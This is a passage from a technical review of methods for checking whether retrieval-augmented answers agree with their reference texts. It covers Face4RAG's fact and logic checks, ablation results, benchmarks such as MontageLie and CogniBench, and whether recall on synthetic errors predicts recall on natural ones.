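1. **Splitting.** GPT-4 separates sentences only if they have no strong connection in meaning or logic. It replaces pronouns so that each segment makes sense alone, and keeps the original sentence structure as far as possible, which reduces the risk of adding claims that the answer didn't make. The prompt includes worked examples of linked sentences, pronouns and unusual formats.
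2. **Fact check.** For each segment, GPT-4 lists the points of information, finds the matching content in the reference and compares the two. The segment passes only if every point agrees with the reference.
3. **Logic check.** GPT-4 finds the part of the reference relevant to the segment and works out the logical structure of both. It identifies the connections, classes them as causal, conditional or another kind, and assigns each part of the sentence a role, such as cause or effect. It then compares the two structures.
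4. **Verdict.** The answer passes only if every segment passes both checks.

The first step keeps the coffee sentence whole. The sentence passes the fact check because the reference supports its points about sleep and coffee. It fails the logic check, and the answer fails with it, since the word "because" presents coffee as the cause of shorter sleep, while the reference only reports the two findings side by side.

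Under the strict verdict rule, each additional verdict adds another chance of a false alarm. A correct answer with five segments gets ten verdicts, and one mistake is enough to flag it. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the method would flag almost 10% of such answers. Its actual false-alarm rate on the synthetic set was 3.8%.

### Removing one part at a time

Xu and colleagues tested the design with ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the method and ran it again on the same synthetic answers. In one, they replaced their splitting step with the conventional one from RAGAS, and in another they removed the logic check. The table gives recall in percent.

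| Type of answer | Full method | Conventional splitting | No logic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 97.0 | 90.5 | 97.0 |
| Contradiction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Entity inversion | 98.8 | 74.1 | 97.5 |
| Conflation | 76.2 | 41.3 | 66.7 |
| Conceptual substitution | 98.6 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| Overgeneralization | 90.2 | 42.9 | 83.9 |
| Causal confusion | 92.9 | 32.1 | 35.7 |
| Confusion of conditions | 80.0 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
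| False inclusion | 51.2 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| Other logical fallacy | 90.7 | 44.2 | 65.1 |
| *Correct answers wrongly flagged* | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

Recall on causal confusion falls sharply in both tests, probably because the splitting method and the logic check depend on each other. With conventional splitting, the logic check receives single facts with no connections to compare. Without the logic check, the coffee sentence stays whole, but the fact check splits it into separate points and finds support for each. An evaluator therefore has to check the link between facts as well as keep them together.

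The full method flags an answer if either check fails, so removing the logic check can only remove flags, as long as the fact check gives the same verdicts in both runs. The percentages imply that the logic check caught 62 wrong answers that the fact check missed, 51 of them with logical errors, and raised five extra false alarms. Those 62 included 16 of the 28 causal errors, far too many to be chance.

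The result for splitting is harder to interpret. Conventional splitting caught 202 fewer errors than the full method, and 81 of those were not logical errors, including 40 entity inversions. An entity inversion such as "Night-shift nurses slept 7 hours" is still false when it stands alone, so a lost logical link probably does not explain those misses. The test also replaced the whole splitting prompt, including the worked examples and the rules on pronouns and sentence structure. It therefore shows that the new splitting step helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from keeping linked sentences together.

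The sample contained only 28 causal errors, which also limits what the figures can show. The full method caught 26 of them, compared with 9 with conventional splitting and 10 without the logic check. The drops are real, but their size is uncertain because the 95% Wilson intervals for the two reduced versions run from 18% to 51% and from 21% to 54%. A difference of one answer is also too small to show which part matters more. It is unclear why the reduced versions caught even 9 or 10. The fact check may sometimes detect a false cause, or those answers may contain other errors that GPT-4 added.

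Even the full method missed 20 of the 41 false inclusion errors. In the paper's example of this error, "such as" wrongly turns two benefits of exercise into examples of a third. The method may miss these errors because its description of the logic check lists causal and conditional links as examples but not inclusion. A model looking for causes and conditions could easily overlook "such as".

In a third ablation, GPT-4 had to give its verdicts without writing out the intermediate steps. Recall over all wrong answers barely changed, from 92.2% to 91.9%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 3.8% to 48.7%. Recall alone would therefore be misleading, because the written steps help GPT-4 recognise correct answers much more than they help it find wrong ones.

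### Other ways to keep the connections

Several later methods change the splitting step to preserve more meaning. The evaluator in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* must keep negation, quantities, time markers and modality (words such as "may" and "must"). But it splits each sentence separately, so it could still lose a causal link between two sentences, as in "They drank more coffee. As a result, they slept less."

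The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model list the relationships in a sentence before splitting it. The list covers causes, conditions, membership and examples introduced by "such as", which correspond to three of Face4RAG's four logical types. The next step still requires the smallest possible factual units, so the model has to balance keeping each unit small against keeping its meaning complete. *TriQua* (2026) instead writes facts as relation triplets and adds labels for qualifiers, so a condition can be marked explicitly.

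*TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news claims, stores the connections separately. Its splitter returns the single claims, a logical formula that joins them and a list of causal links. For the coffee sentence, the list would contain a link from coffee to shorter sleep. If the splitter returns no valid result, the system checks the whole claim as one unit.

An evaluator must then compare the stored link with the reference. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) does this by extracting relations such as "cause" and "prevent" from the claim and the evidence, then using rules to test whether they are consistent. Two "prevent" relations in a row count as a "cause", since preventing something that prevents an event helps bring the event about. These rules make the comparison explicit, but they depend on extracting the right relation from each text.

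### True events in a misleading order

The MontageLie benchmark, introduced in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), tests the same weakness with longer texts. It rearranges true events so that they suggest a false story. In one example, Mike is violent, his relationship with Amy ends, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version keeps all these events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

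The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini divides each summary into events, a program shuffles them, and GPT-4o mini writes a new account by adding one event at a time in the shuffled order. The disorder of *n* events is the share of pairs in the wrong order:

$$D=\frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives *D* = 0.1. The error is harder to find when there is less disorder, so *D* is 0.80 to 0.90 at the easiest level and 0.05 to 0.15 at the hardest. In a human check of 200 misleading accounts, at least 96% at every level had a changed meaning, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

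Zheng and colleagues also built an evaluator, DoveScore, that checks the order of events. It splits the text into events and descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. If *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the shares of correct events and descriptions, and *α* is the share of all facts that are events, then

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,(1-D)+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

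Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but 40% of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore would give it a perfect 1, while DoveScore would give it 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68.

The table gives the AUROC of three methods, all running on GPT-4o mini. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
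| Judging the whole text | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore performed at chance level even when most of the events were out of order. Judging the whole text with the same model was clearly better, but still poor. DoveScore improved greatly on FActScore but hardly at all on whole-text judging, so checking the order of events mainly recovered what splitting the text into single facts had lost.

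Differences in style may have affected the comparison, because the correct summaries come from existing data sets and GPT-4o mini wrote the misleading ones. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, scored about 0.54 at every level of difficulty. Because this score didn't change with the amount of disorder, it probably reflects wording rather than order. However, the evaluators gave similar scores to the correct summaries and to GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of them, which suggests that style had little effect on their results.

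MontageLie's sources average about 4,200 words, which makes it harder than most RAG evaluation in that respect. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the low scores for whole-text judging are weak evidence of how the strongest judges of late 2026 would perform. FActScore's failure is less likely to depend on the model, because even a better model can't check the order of the facts after the split has removed it.

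### Statements that go beyond the reported facts

Besides unsupported causes, models add other inferences, such as explanations, evaluations and conclusions. In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call these cognitive statements, as opposed to factual statements, which restate the source. They had GPT-4 write conversations based on supplied texts, and annotators labelled 2,516 sentences.

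Because an inference is rarely stated in the source, the annotators needed a standard for deciding which ones to accept. They asked up to three questions, based on how courts treat indirect evidence:

- Is the statement reasonable to believe? If not, it is misleading.
- Does it follow from the source? If not, it is speculative.
- Is it the only reasonable interpretation? If not, it is reliable, and if so, it is unequivocal.

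For example, suppose a text says that a shop admits only customers who are over 21 or accompanied by an adult. The statement that this policy helps keep the shop's products from underage customers goes beyond the text but follows from it. The claim that coffee shortened the nurses' sleep is plausible, but it would be speculative because the survey doesn't establish it.

Tang, Li and colleagues count misleading and speculative statements as errors. By this standard, 64.8% of the cognitive statements were wrong, compared with 13.9% of the factual ones. Nearly all the wrong cognitive statements were speculative, and only 2.6% of cognitive statements were misleading. The high rate therefore depends heavily on counting statements the source doesn't support as errors, as Face4RAG also does.

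The benchmark's F1 scores for detectors require careful interpretation because errors are much more common among cognitive statements. The last row of the table, calculated from the error rates above, is approximate because the benchmark weights sentences by length.

| Detector | F1, factual statements | F1, cognitive statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt | 0.468 | 0.660 |
| Detector trained on RAGTruth | 0.453 | 0.112 |
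| CogniDet, a small model trained on similar data | 0.644 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4 with contrasting examples and five votes | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Flagging every statement | 0.24 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt seems to do better on cognitive statements than on factual ones. But it scores below a detector that flags everything on cognitive statements, and well above that baseline on factual ones. The detector trained on RAGTruth has learned to find unsupported facts and misses most unsupported inferences. GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included examples of acceptable and unacceptable inferences, so part of its difficulty was that the ordinary prompt didn't make clear which standard to apply.

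### Newer judges on causes, conditions and scope

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on errors close to Face4RAG's logical types. GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation and a flawed one for each question, and the judge chose the better one. The flaws included reversed logic, overstated claims and missing qualifications. Most judges were over 90% accurate on most kinds of error, so the paper also reported results on harder items.

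The first three result columns cover 245 items on which at least one judge had failed. The last column covers 30 missing qualifications from a separate hard set, which the researchers built without using the judges' errors. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Missing qualification | Missing qualification, separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 59.2 | 36.7 |
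| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 96.1 | 70.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 90.8 | 61.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1 | 72.4 | 56.4 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 73.7 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.1 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.1 | 48.7 | 62.8 | 51.7 |

The better judges handled reversed logic and overclaims fairly well, although the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on reversed logic runs from 70% to 100%. Missing qualifications were much harder. On the separate set, five of the seven judges chose the correct answer less than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini scored highest, but so close to 50% that they may have been guessing.

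These judges had no retrieved text, so they had to know the missing qualification themselves, whereas a RAG evaluator could find it in the reference. The results also depend on which model wrote the errors, since a Claude model's errors were up to 40 points harder than GPT-4o's at a similar level of subtlety. The newest judges tested are from 2025.

Tests of longer reasoning also found weaknesses in judges. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaces one step in a verified chain of reasoning with a step that doesn't follow, and finds that the ranking of judges depends on whether they have to detect the error, locate it or judge whether steps are missing. *Time to REFLECT* concludes that current judges are still limited in how well they evaluate reasoning.

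A judge that checks carefully for errors of scope may also reject sound claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 could label claims as overstated, and in a sample of 102 it flagged 12 that one annotator considered supported. In a different sample, labelled by another annotator, the three judges under test wrongly flagged only 3 to 5 of 55 supported claims, and GPT-5.2 missed one of the 46 unsupported ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore reflect how strictly each annotator read borderline claims.

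### What whole-answer judging gains and loses

Judging the whole answer preserves the connections between facts but doesn't ensure that the judge examines them, as MontageLie and the ablation without the logic check both show. It may also make the judge less thorough about details.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, used closely matched prompts to compare splitting an answer into single facts with judging it whole. On answers containing common misconceptions, splitting was 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate across four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. Splitting an answer doesn't list what is missing from it, and on answers that left out half of the reference's content, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate and used fewer tokens.

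Zhang also tried splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each part. This could help catch a dropped condition, such as the missing year of night work when an answer says that any nurse with a referral can join. On the incomplete answers, this method was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than whole-answer judging and used 28% to 29% more tokens. But an omission isn't always an inconsistency. In a smaller test on answers written by a language model, the method flagged most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete, so it could cause many false alarms on short but correct RAG answers.

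A model can also split an answer while it still has access to the original. Eliav and colleagues told four reasoning models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to split each claim, find evidence for the parts and combine the verdicts in one pass. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.76 points compared with simply asking for a verdict. They don't report logical errors separately, and under their rule for combining verdicts, the coffee sentence would still pass if the model left out the cause when splitting it.

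L-Face4RAG, which checks facts and logic separately, has the best evidence on logical errors labelled by type, and its five extra false alarms among 394 correct answers seem a small drawback. False alarms may be more common in practice, because Face4RAG doesn't pair its logical errors with matching correct answers, such as ones that repeat a cause the reference does state.

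## Whether scores on written-in errors predict performance on real ones

L-Face4RAG caught 92% of the wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote on purpose for Face4RAG, but only 76% of those that models gave while answering questions normally. Belikova and Rykov warn that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, because synthetic errors reflect the procedure that made them. Synthetic scores may still show which of two evaluators is better, even if they overstate how good both are.

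### The errors in Face4RAG's real answers

Xu and colleagues collected Face4RAG's 1,200 real answers by putting the same 200 questions to six models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Baichuan2, ChatGLM3, Qwen-14B and a Chinese version of Alpaca. The error rates in the paper imply that 441 of the answers were inconsistent, and annotators assigned error types to these.

Of the inconsistent answers, 73.8% had hallucination errors, 28.3% had knowledge errors and 7.0% had logical errors; some had more than one type. The label counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for each model, with two evident misprints in the Baichuan2 figures corrected.

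| Type of error | Labels in real answers | Share of real labels | Share of synthetic wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 318 | 67.5% | 22.0% |
| Contradiction | 58 | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| Conceptual substitution | 32 | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Entity inversion | 21 | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Overgeneralization | 15 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Conflation | 11 | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Causal confusion | 7 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
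| Confusion of conditions | 4 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| False inclusion | 4 | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Other logical fallacy | 0 | 0% | 4.8% |
| Other errors | 1 | 0.2% | – |

The labels add up to 471. (The shares by category fit a total of 431 inconsistent answers better than 441. The paper doesn't explain this, but the difference is too small to affect the results below.) Logical errors make up about 30% of the synthetic wrong answers but only 6% of the real labels, so an evaluator's overall recall on the synthetic set depends heavily on errors that these six models rarely made.

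### A prediction from the synthetic results

Reweighting can correct for this difference in the mix of types. If an evaluator caught real errors of each type as often as synthetic ones, its recall on the real answers would be roughly

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_t n_tR_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

where *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of real labels of type *t* and *R<sub>t</sub>* is the evaluator's recall on synthetic errors of that type. Xu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their published figures are sufficient for it.

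L-Face4RAG's recall on synthetic hallucination errors was 97.0%. At that rate, it would catch about 308 of the 318 real ones. The same calculation gives about 119 of the 122 knowledge errors and 25 of the 30 logical errors, for a total of 452 of 470, or 96%, excluding the one "other" error. Its measured recall on real answers was 75.96%, or 335 of 441.

The mix of error types can't explain this gap of 20 percentage points. Real errors are mostly of types that L-Face4RAG catches well, so correcting for the mix raises the prediction from 92% to 96%, further from the measured value. Mistakes in the type labels wouldn't explain much of the gap either. False inclusion is the only type for which L-Face4RAG's recall on synthetic errors was below 76%. It would have to make up about 45% of the real errors to lower the prediction to the measured value, but only four of the 471 labels are false inclusions.

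The calculation counts labels, while recall is measured over answers. The evaluator has two chances to flag an answer with two types of error, so this difference should, if anything, make the measured recall higher than the prediction.

### Possible causes of the gap

L-Face4RAG was worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones when the answers were real. It missed more errors, and its false-alarm rate also rose, from 3.8% to 5.4% (41 of 759 correct answers). Greater leniency could explain the missed errors, but it would have lowered the false-alarm rate.

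One likely reason is that the real wrong answers contain fewer inconsistent segments, about 2.0 on average compared with 3.3 in the synthetic ones. If an evaluator caught each inconsistent segment independently with a probability of 63%, it would flag 96% of answers with 3.3 such segments and 86% of those with 2.0. That difference could explain about half of the gap. The estimate is rough because it uses averages and treats all segments as equally hard to catch.

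The real errors may also be subtler than synthetic errors of the same type. Some of GPT-4's synthetic hallucination errors were completely off the topic of the reference, which is probably rare in answers from a working system. But off-topic errors alone don't explain the gap. L-Face4RAG missed six of the 199 synthetic hallucination errors. Even if all six were at the hardest of the three difficulty levels, its recall there would be 91%, assuming the levels were equally large.

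Labelling is another possible cause, because annotators can disagree about natural errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding unsupported passages, has a separate category for missed "errors" whose human label is questionable. If labelling were the only cause in Face4RAG, about 22% of the answers marked inconsistent, or nearly 100, would have to be correct. That seems too many, but a smaller number is plausible, especially among true additions, which a GPT-4 evaluator might not flag.

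A researcher could separate these causes by giving new annotators the 106 real errors that L-Face4RAG missed, mixed with some that it caught and some correct answers. Without seeing the earlier labels or L-Face4RAG's verdicts, the annotators would judge whether each answer was wrong and count its wrong segments.

### Rankings of the five evaluators

The paper reports only overall accuracy on the real answers for the four older evaluators, but the same reweighting can predict that too. If *q* is the share of wrong answers (36.75%) and *F* is the false-alarm rate on the synthetic set, the predicted accuracy is

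$$q\hat R+(1-q)(1-F)$$

FActScore and RAGAS ran on GPT-4, as in the earlier comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on synthetic answers | Predicted accuracy on real answers | Measured accuracy on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Face4RAG | 93.4 | 96.2 | 87.8 |
| RefChecker | 78.5 | 81.9 | 68.3 |
| RAGAS | 76.4 | 79.7 | 72.9 |
| FActScore | 71.8 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| FELM | 68.1 | 69.3 | 55.0 |

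All five evaluators did worse than predicted, FActScore by less than a point and FELM and RefChecker by about 14 points. FActScore's accuracy fell by 17 points from the synthetic set to the real one, mainly because it flags most correct answers, which are much more common in the real set. Passing every real answer would have been right 63.3% of the time, more often than FActScore or FELM.

The rankings held up better than the scores. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between the ranking of evaluators on their synthetic answers and the ranking on seven public English data sets, and another of 0.9 between the ranking on their real answers and the public one. They don't report the correlation between the synthetic and real rankings. Spearman's formula gives it, with *d<sub>i</sub>* as the difference between an evaluator's two ranks and *n* as the number of evaluators:

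$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8$$

With only five evaluators, a rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence. A random ranking would reach 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, and part of the agreement comes from L-Face4RAG ranking first on both sets. RefChecker and RAGAS swap places between the sets, and so do FActScore and FELM. FELM's lead of 0.3 points over FActScore on the real answers is too small to be evidence of a difference, but RAGAS's lead of nearly five points over RefChecker probably is evidence of one. Anyone who chose between RAGAS and RefChecker by their synthetic scores would have picked the worse evaluator for these six models.

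### What happened when parts of L-Face4RAG were removed

Synthetic errors did help to show which parts of L-Face4RAG were useful. Xu and colleagues tested the method with one part removed or replaced, then repeated these tests on the real answers.

| Version | Synthetic recall | Synthetic false alarms | Real recall | Real false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.15% | 3.81% | 75.96% | 5.40% |
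| No logic check | 85.30% | 2.54% | 70.75% | 4.35% |
| Conventional splitting | 69.83% | 8.38% | 66.21% | 17.13% |
| No written steps | 91.93% | 48.73% | 81.86% | 44.01% |

Recall minus false alarms ranks the four versions in the same order on both sets, with the full method first and the version without written steps last. A developer with only the synthetic answers would have made the right decision about each part.

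Adding the logic check raised recall on the real answers from 70.75% to 75.96%. If the fact check gave the same verdicts in both runs, the logic check flagged 23 (18%) of the 129 wrong answers that the fact check had missed and only 8 (1%) of the 726 correct answers that it had passed.

The measured gain of five points is larger than the mix of error types predicts. Reweighting the synthetic results by that mix gives a gain of about two points. Annotators assigned only 30 logical labels in the real set, and the fact check should have caught many of those errors by itself. The logic check therefore probably also caught other kinds of error, or logical errors that annotators had labelled as something else.

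Conventional splitting hurt performance differently on the two sets. On synthetic answers, it mostly lowered recall, by 22 points. On real answers, it lowered recall by 10 points and raised false alarms by 12. The synthetic results correctly predicted that the new splitting method would be better, but they greatly underestimated how many false alarms conventional splitting would cause.

### Detectors trained on synthetic errors

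A detector trained on synthetic errors has more chance to learn their quirks than a prompted one. *HalluPeer* tested this on 1,161 real reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. Two experts checked the reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20 of the reviews. The errors used to train detectors were all synthetic and were in reviews from a different conference.

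| Detector | Real errors caught, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, out of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 264 |

Training on synthetic errors helped both Qwen models catch slightly more real errors and raise fewer false alarms, but the benefit was much larger on the synthetic test. On synthetic reviews from NeurIPS 2024, training on the other conference's reviews raised Youden's *J* (recall minus the false-alarm rate) for Qwen3-32B from about 25 to 72 points. On the real reviews, it rose only from 65 to 78.

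The benefit was smaller partly because the untrained model already caught 95% of the real errors, compared with 61% of the synthetic ones. The real errors may have been easier because the experts could label only those they noticed. A natural test set omits errors too subtle for its annotators to notice, so it can also overstate recall.

Twenty errors are too few to compare recall precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20 and 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20. The difference in false alarms is much clearer. The trained Qwen3-32B raised 252 false alarms among its 272 flags, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had no training on this task, raised 3 among its 20.

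The share of correct flags also depends on how common errors are. In the synthetic test, where about half the reviews contained errors, about 87% of the trained Qwen's flags were correct. On authentic reviews, 7% were correct, even though recall was no lower. The main reason for the drop is that fewer than 2% of the authentic reviews contained an error, though the false-alarm rate also rose from about 13% to 22%. In a separate check, experts examined 200 passages that a trained detector had flagged in authentic reviews and confirmed 11 errors. Some false alarms were passages in which the reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

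HalluPeer also tests whether the trained detector had merely learned Qwen's way of writing errors. When Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead, its detection F1 changed by only one or two points on average. The detector is therefore less likely to depend on one model's style, but all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so it could still have learned a pattern common to all of them.

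A classifier can do well on real text and still depend on style, as *Lost in Speech* (2026) found in Russian and Kazakh. Two classifiers trained only on synthetic examples did at least as well on real, human-written text as on synthetic text. One of them, ReMBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.819 on real Russian text and 0.786 on synthetic text. But when the researchers had truthful articles rewritten in a different style with every fact preserved, the share ReMBERT flagged rose from 35% to 100%. The other, mDeBERTa, flagged 59% of the rewritten truthful articles and 89% of the synthetic false ones, so it was still partly sensitive to the facts. ReMBERT would be useless for checking RAG answers, which are all written by models.

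### HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues think that errors written on request, as in HaluEval, are easier to detect than the natural ones in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. The F1 scores they report, given earlier, seem to support this.

But F1 also depends on how common errors are. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a detector has a lower F1 when errors are rarer, because a larger share of its flags are false. The published scores imply that wrong answers made up about 50% of the test items in HaluEval, 18% in RAGTruth and 35% in TRIVIA+. Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, does not depend on how common errors are. The values below, in percentage points, are calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

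| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 63 | 65 | 53 |
| Mistral model trained separately on each set | 99 | 61 | 47 |
| SelfCheckGPT, running on Claude | 74 | 19 | 50 |

By this measure, the Claude judge did about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth, so its lower F1 on RAGTruth comes from that set's smaller share of wrong answers. But the trained Mistral model was nearly perfect only on HaluEval, the synthetic set, which fits the earlier evidence that HaluEval's wrong answers share a style that a detector can learn.

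The ranking of the detectors also changed. The Claude judge came last of the three on HaluEval but first on both sets of natural errors. Someone who chose a detector by its HaluEval score would have rejected the detector that did best on natural errors. This ranking change is less favorable to synthetic tests than the rank correlation in Face4RAG, although HaluEval lacks Face4RAG's typed prompts and human checks of the labels.

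SelfCheckGPT, which generates further answers and checks whether they agree with the original, scored low on RAGTruth, but a different threshold might have given a better *J*. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to give the highest F1, and it flagged about three-quarters of the correct answers.

These sets differ in the length of their references as well as the origin of their errors. References average 344 characters in HaluEval and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge's F1 was 0.71 to 0.72 for references of up to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones, so longer references may partly explain its lower *J* on that set. A fair test of whether synthetic errors are easier to detect would compare both kinds of error in answers to the same questions, with the same references.

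### A comparison in optimization problems

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in a different field. Their paper, *OptArgus*, studied models that translate a verbal problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations and code. They took 484 problems with correct solutions and inserted one error at a time to make 1,266 synthetic cases. They also had 13 models solve the same problems, and experts labelled the errors in the resulting 6,292 natural solutions.

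The team compared two detectors, both running on DeepSeek-V3.2. One examined the whole solution in a single pass. The other, OptArgus, divided the solution among specialised agents and combined their findings. OptArgus did better on all three sets.

| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions wrongly flagged | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Inserted errors: first finding in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
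| Inserted errors: first finding of the right specific type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural solutions: F1 for detecting an error | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The synthetic errors thus correctly predicted which detector would do better on natural ones. The results don't show whether the size of the advantage carried over, because the two tests use different measures. F1 on the natural solutions falls with every false alarm, whereas the test on inserted errors includes only wrong solutions and so can't count false alarms on correct ones. Much of OptArgus's advantage on natural solutions may therefore come from raising fewer false alarms on correct solutions.

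The mix of errors differed here too. Mistakes in the objective, such as minimising a quantity that should be maximised, make up 18 of the 83 specific error types on the team's list. They made up about 4% of the category labels in the natural solutions, while errors in the variables made up 46%. A list with a similar number of types in each category can therefore give a rare kind of mistake far more weight than it has in practice.

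### Why old error frequencies should not be reused

Reweighting synthetic scores requires knowing how often each type of error occurs, and Face4RAG's frequencies describe only models from 2023 and 2024 answering those 200 questions. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports that in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which dates from the same period, the share of answers with errors ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. In Face4RAG, 40% of GPT-4's answers had errors. The two datasets differed in GPT-4 version, language, questions and instructions to annotators. GPT-4's answers in Face4RAG were also more than twice as long as GPT-3.5's, which left more room for additions.

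The errors may also differ in ways that matter to an evaluator. Shen measured how closely the sentences of an answer resembled the retrieved passages. For Llama 2 models, supported answers resembled the passages slightly more than answers with errors did. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the reverse was true. One GPT-4 answer followed the wording of the passages closely but still contained an error. The differences were small, and the GPT-4 result rests on only about six wrong answers. Still, the results illustrate how a clue that helps an evaluator detect one model's errors could mislead it about another's.

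The errors a paper studies can be older than its publication date suggests. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions*, labelled 800 responses from real conversations and found errors in 251 (31.4%). Of these, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the conversation itself. But the conversations were ordinary chats from April to August 2023, not answers from retrieved documents.

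More recent measurements of RAG answers give very different mixes of errors. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers from two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Of these, 53% got an exact value wrong, such as a command or version number, 24% were incomplete, and 19% lacked the right source passage. Only 4% added unsupported statements, the kind of error that dominates in Face4RAG. These shares aren't directly comparable with Face4RAG's, because an incomplete answer can be fully consistent with its reference.

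*RAGalyst* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on specialised documents and found factual contradictions in only 3.9% of the answers examined. Among the better answers, the most common problem by far was too much detail. By contrast, in the 2026 study of answers about heart disease described earlier, about two-thirds of the errors were wrong thresholds or changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation.

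The frequency of overgeneralization depends especially on how it is defined. Face4RAG's definition requires a claim to be extended to a broader group or category, whereas *SHAM-Bench* also includes changes in strength or certainty, such as turning "may help" into "helps". Overgeneralization accounts for 3% of the labels in Face4RAG's real answers, but annotators may easily overlook it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* rechecked RAGTruth and found that unsupported generalizations were the largest group among the errors the original annotators had missed.

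These differences can change which evaluator seems good enough. Weighting the synthetic results by Face4RAG's real mix of error types gives a predicted recall of 90% for RAGAS. For a newer model whose errors were half hallucination errors and half overgeneralizations, the same calculation would give 76%. A developer should count the error types in a recent sample of the system's own answers. The sample should also be large enough to measure recall directly, since reweighting alone overestimated L-Face4RAG's recall by 20 points.
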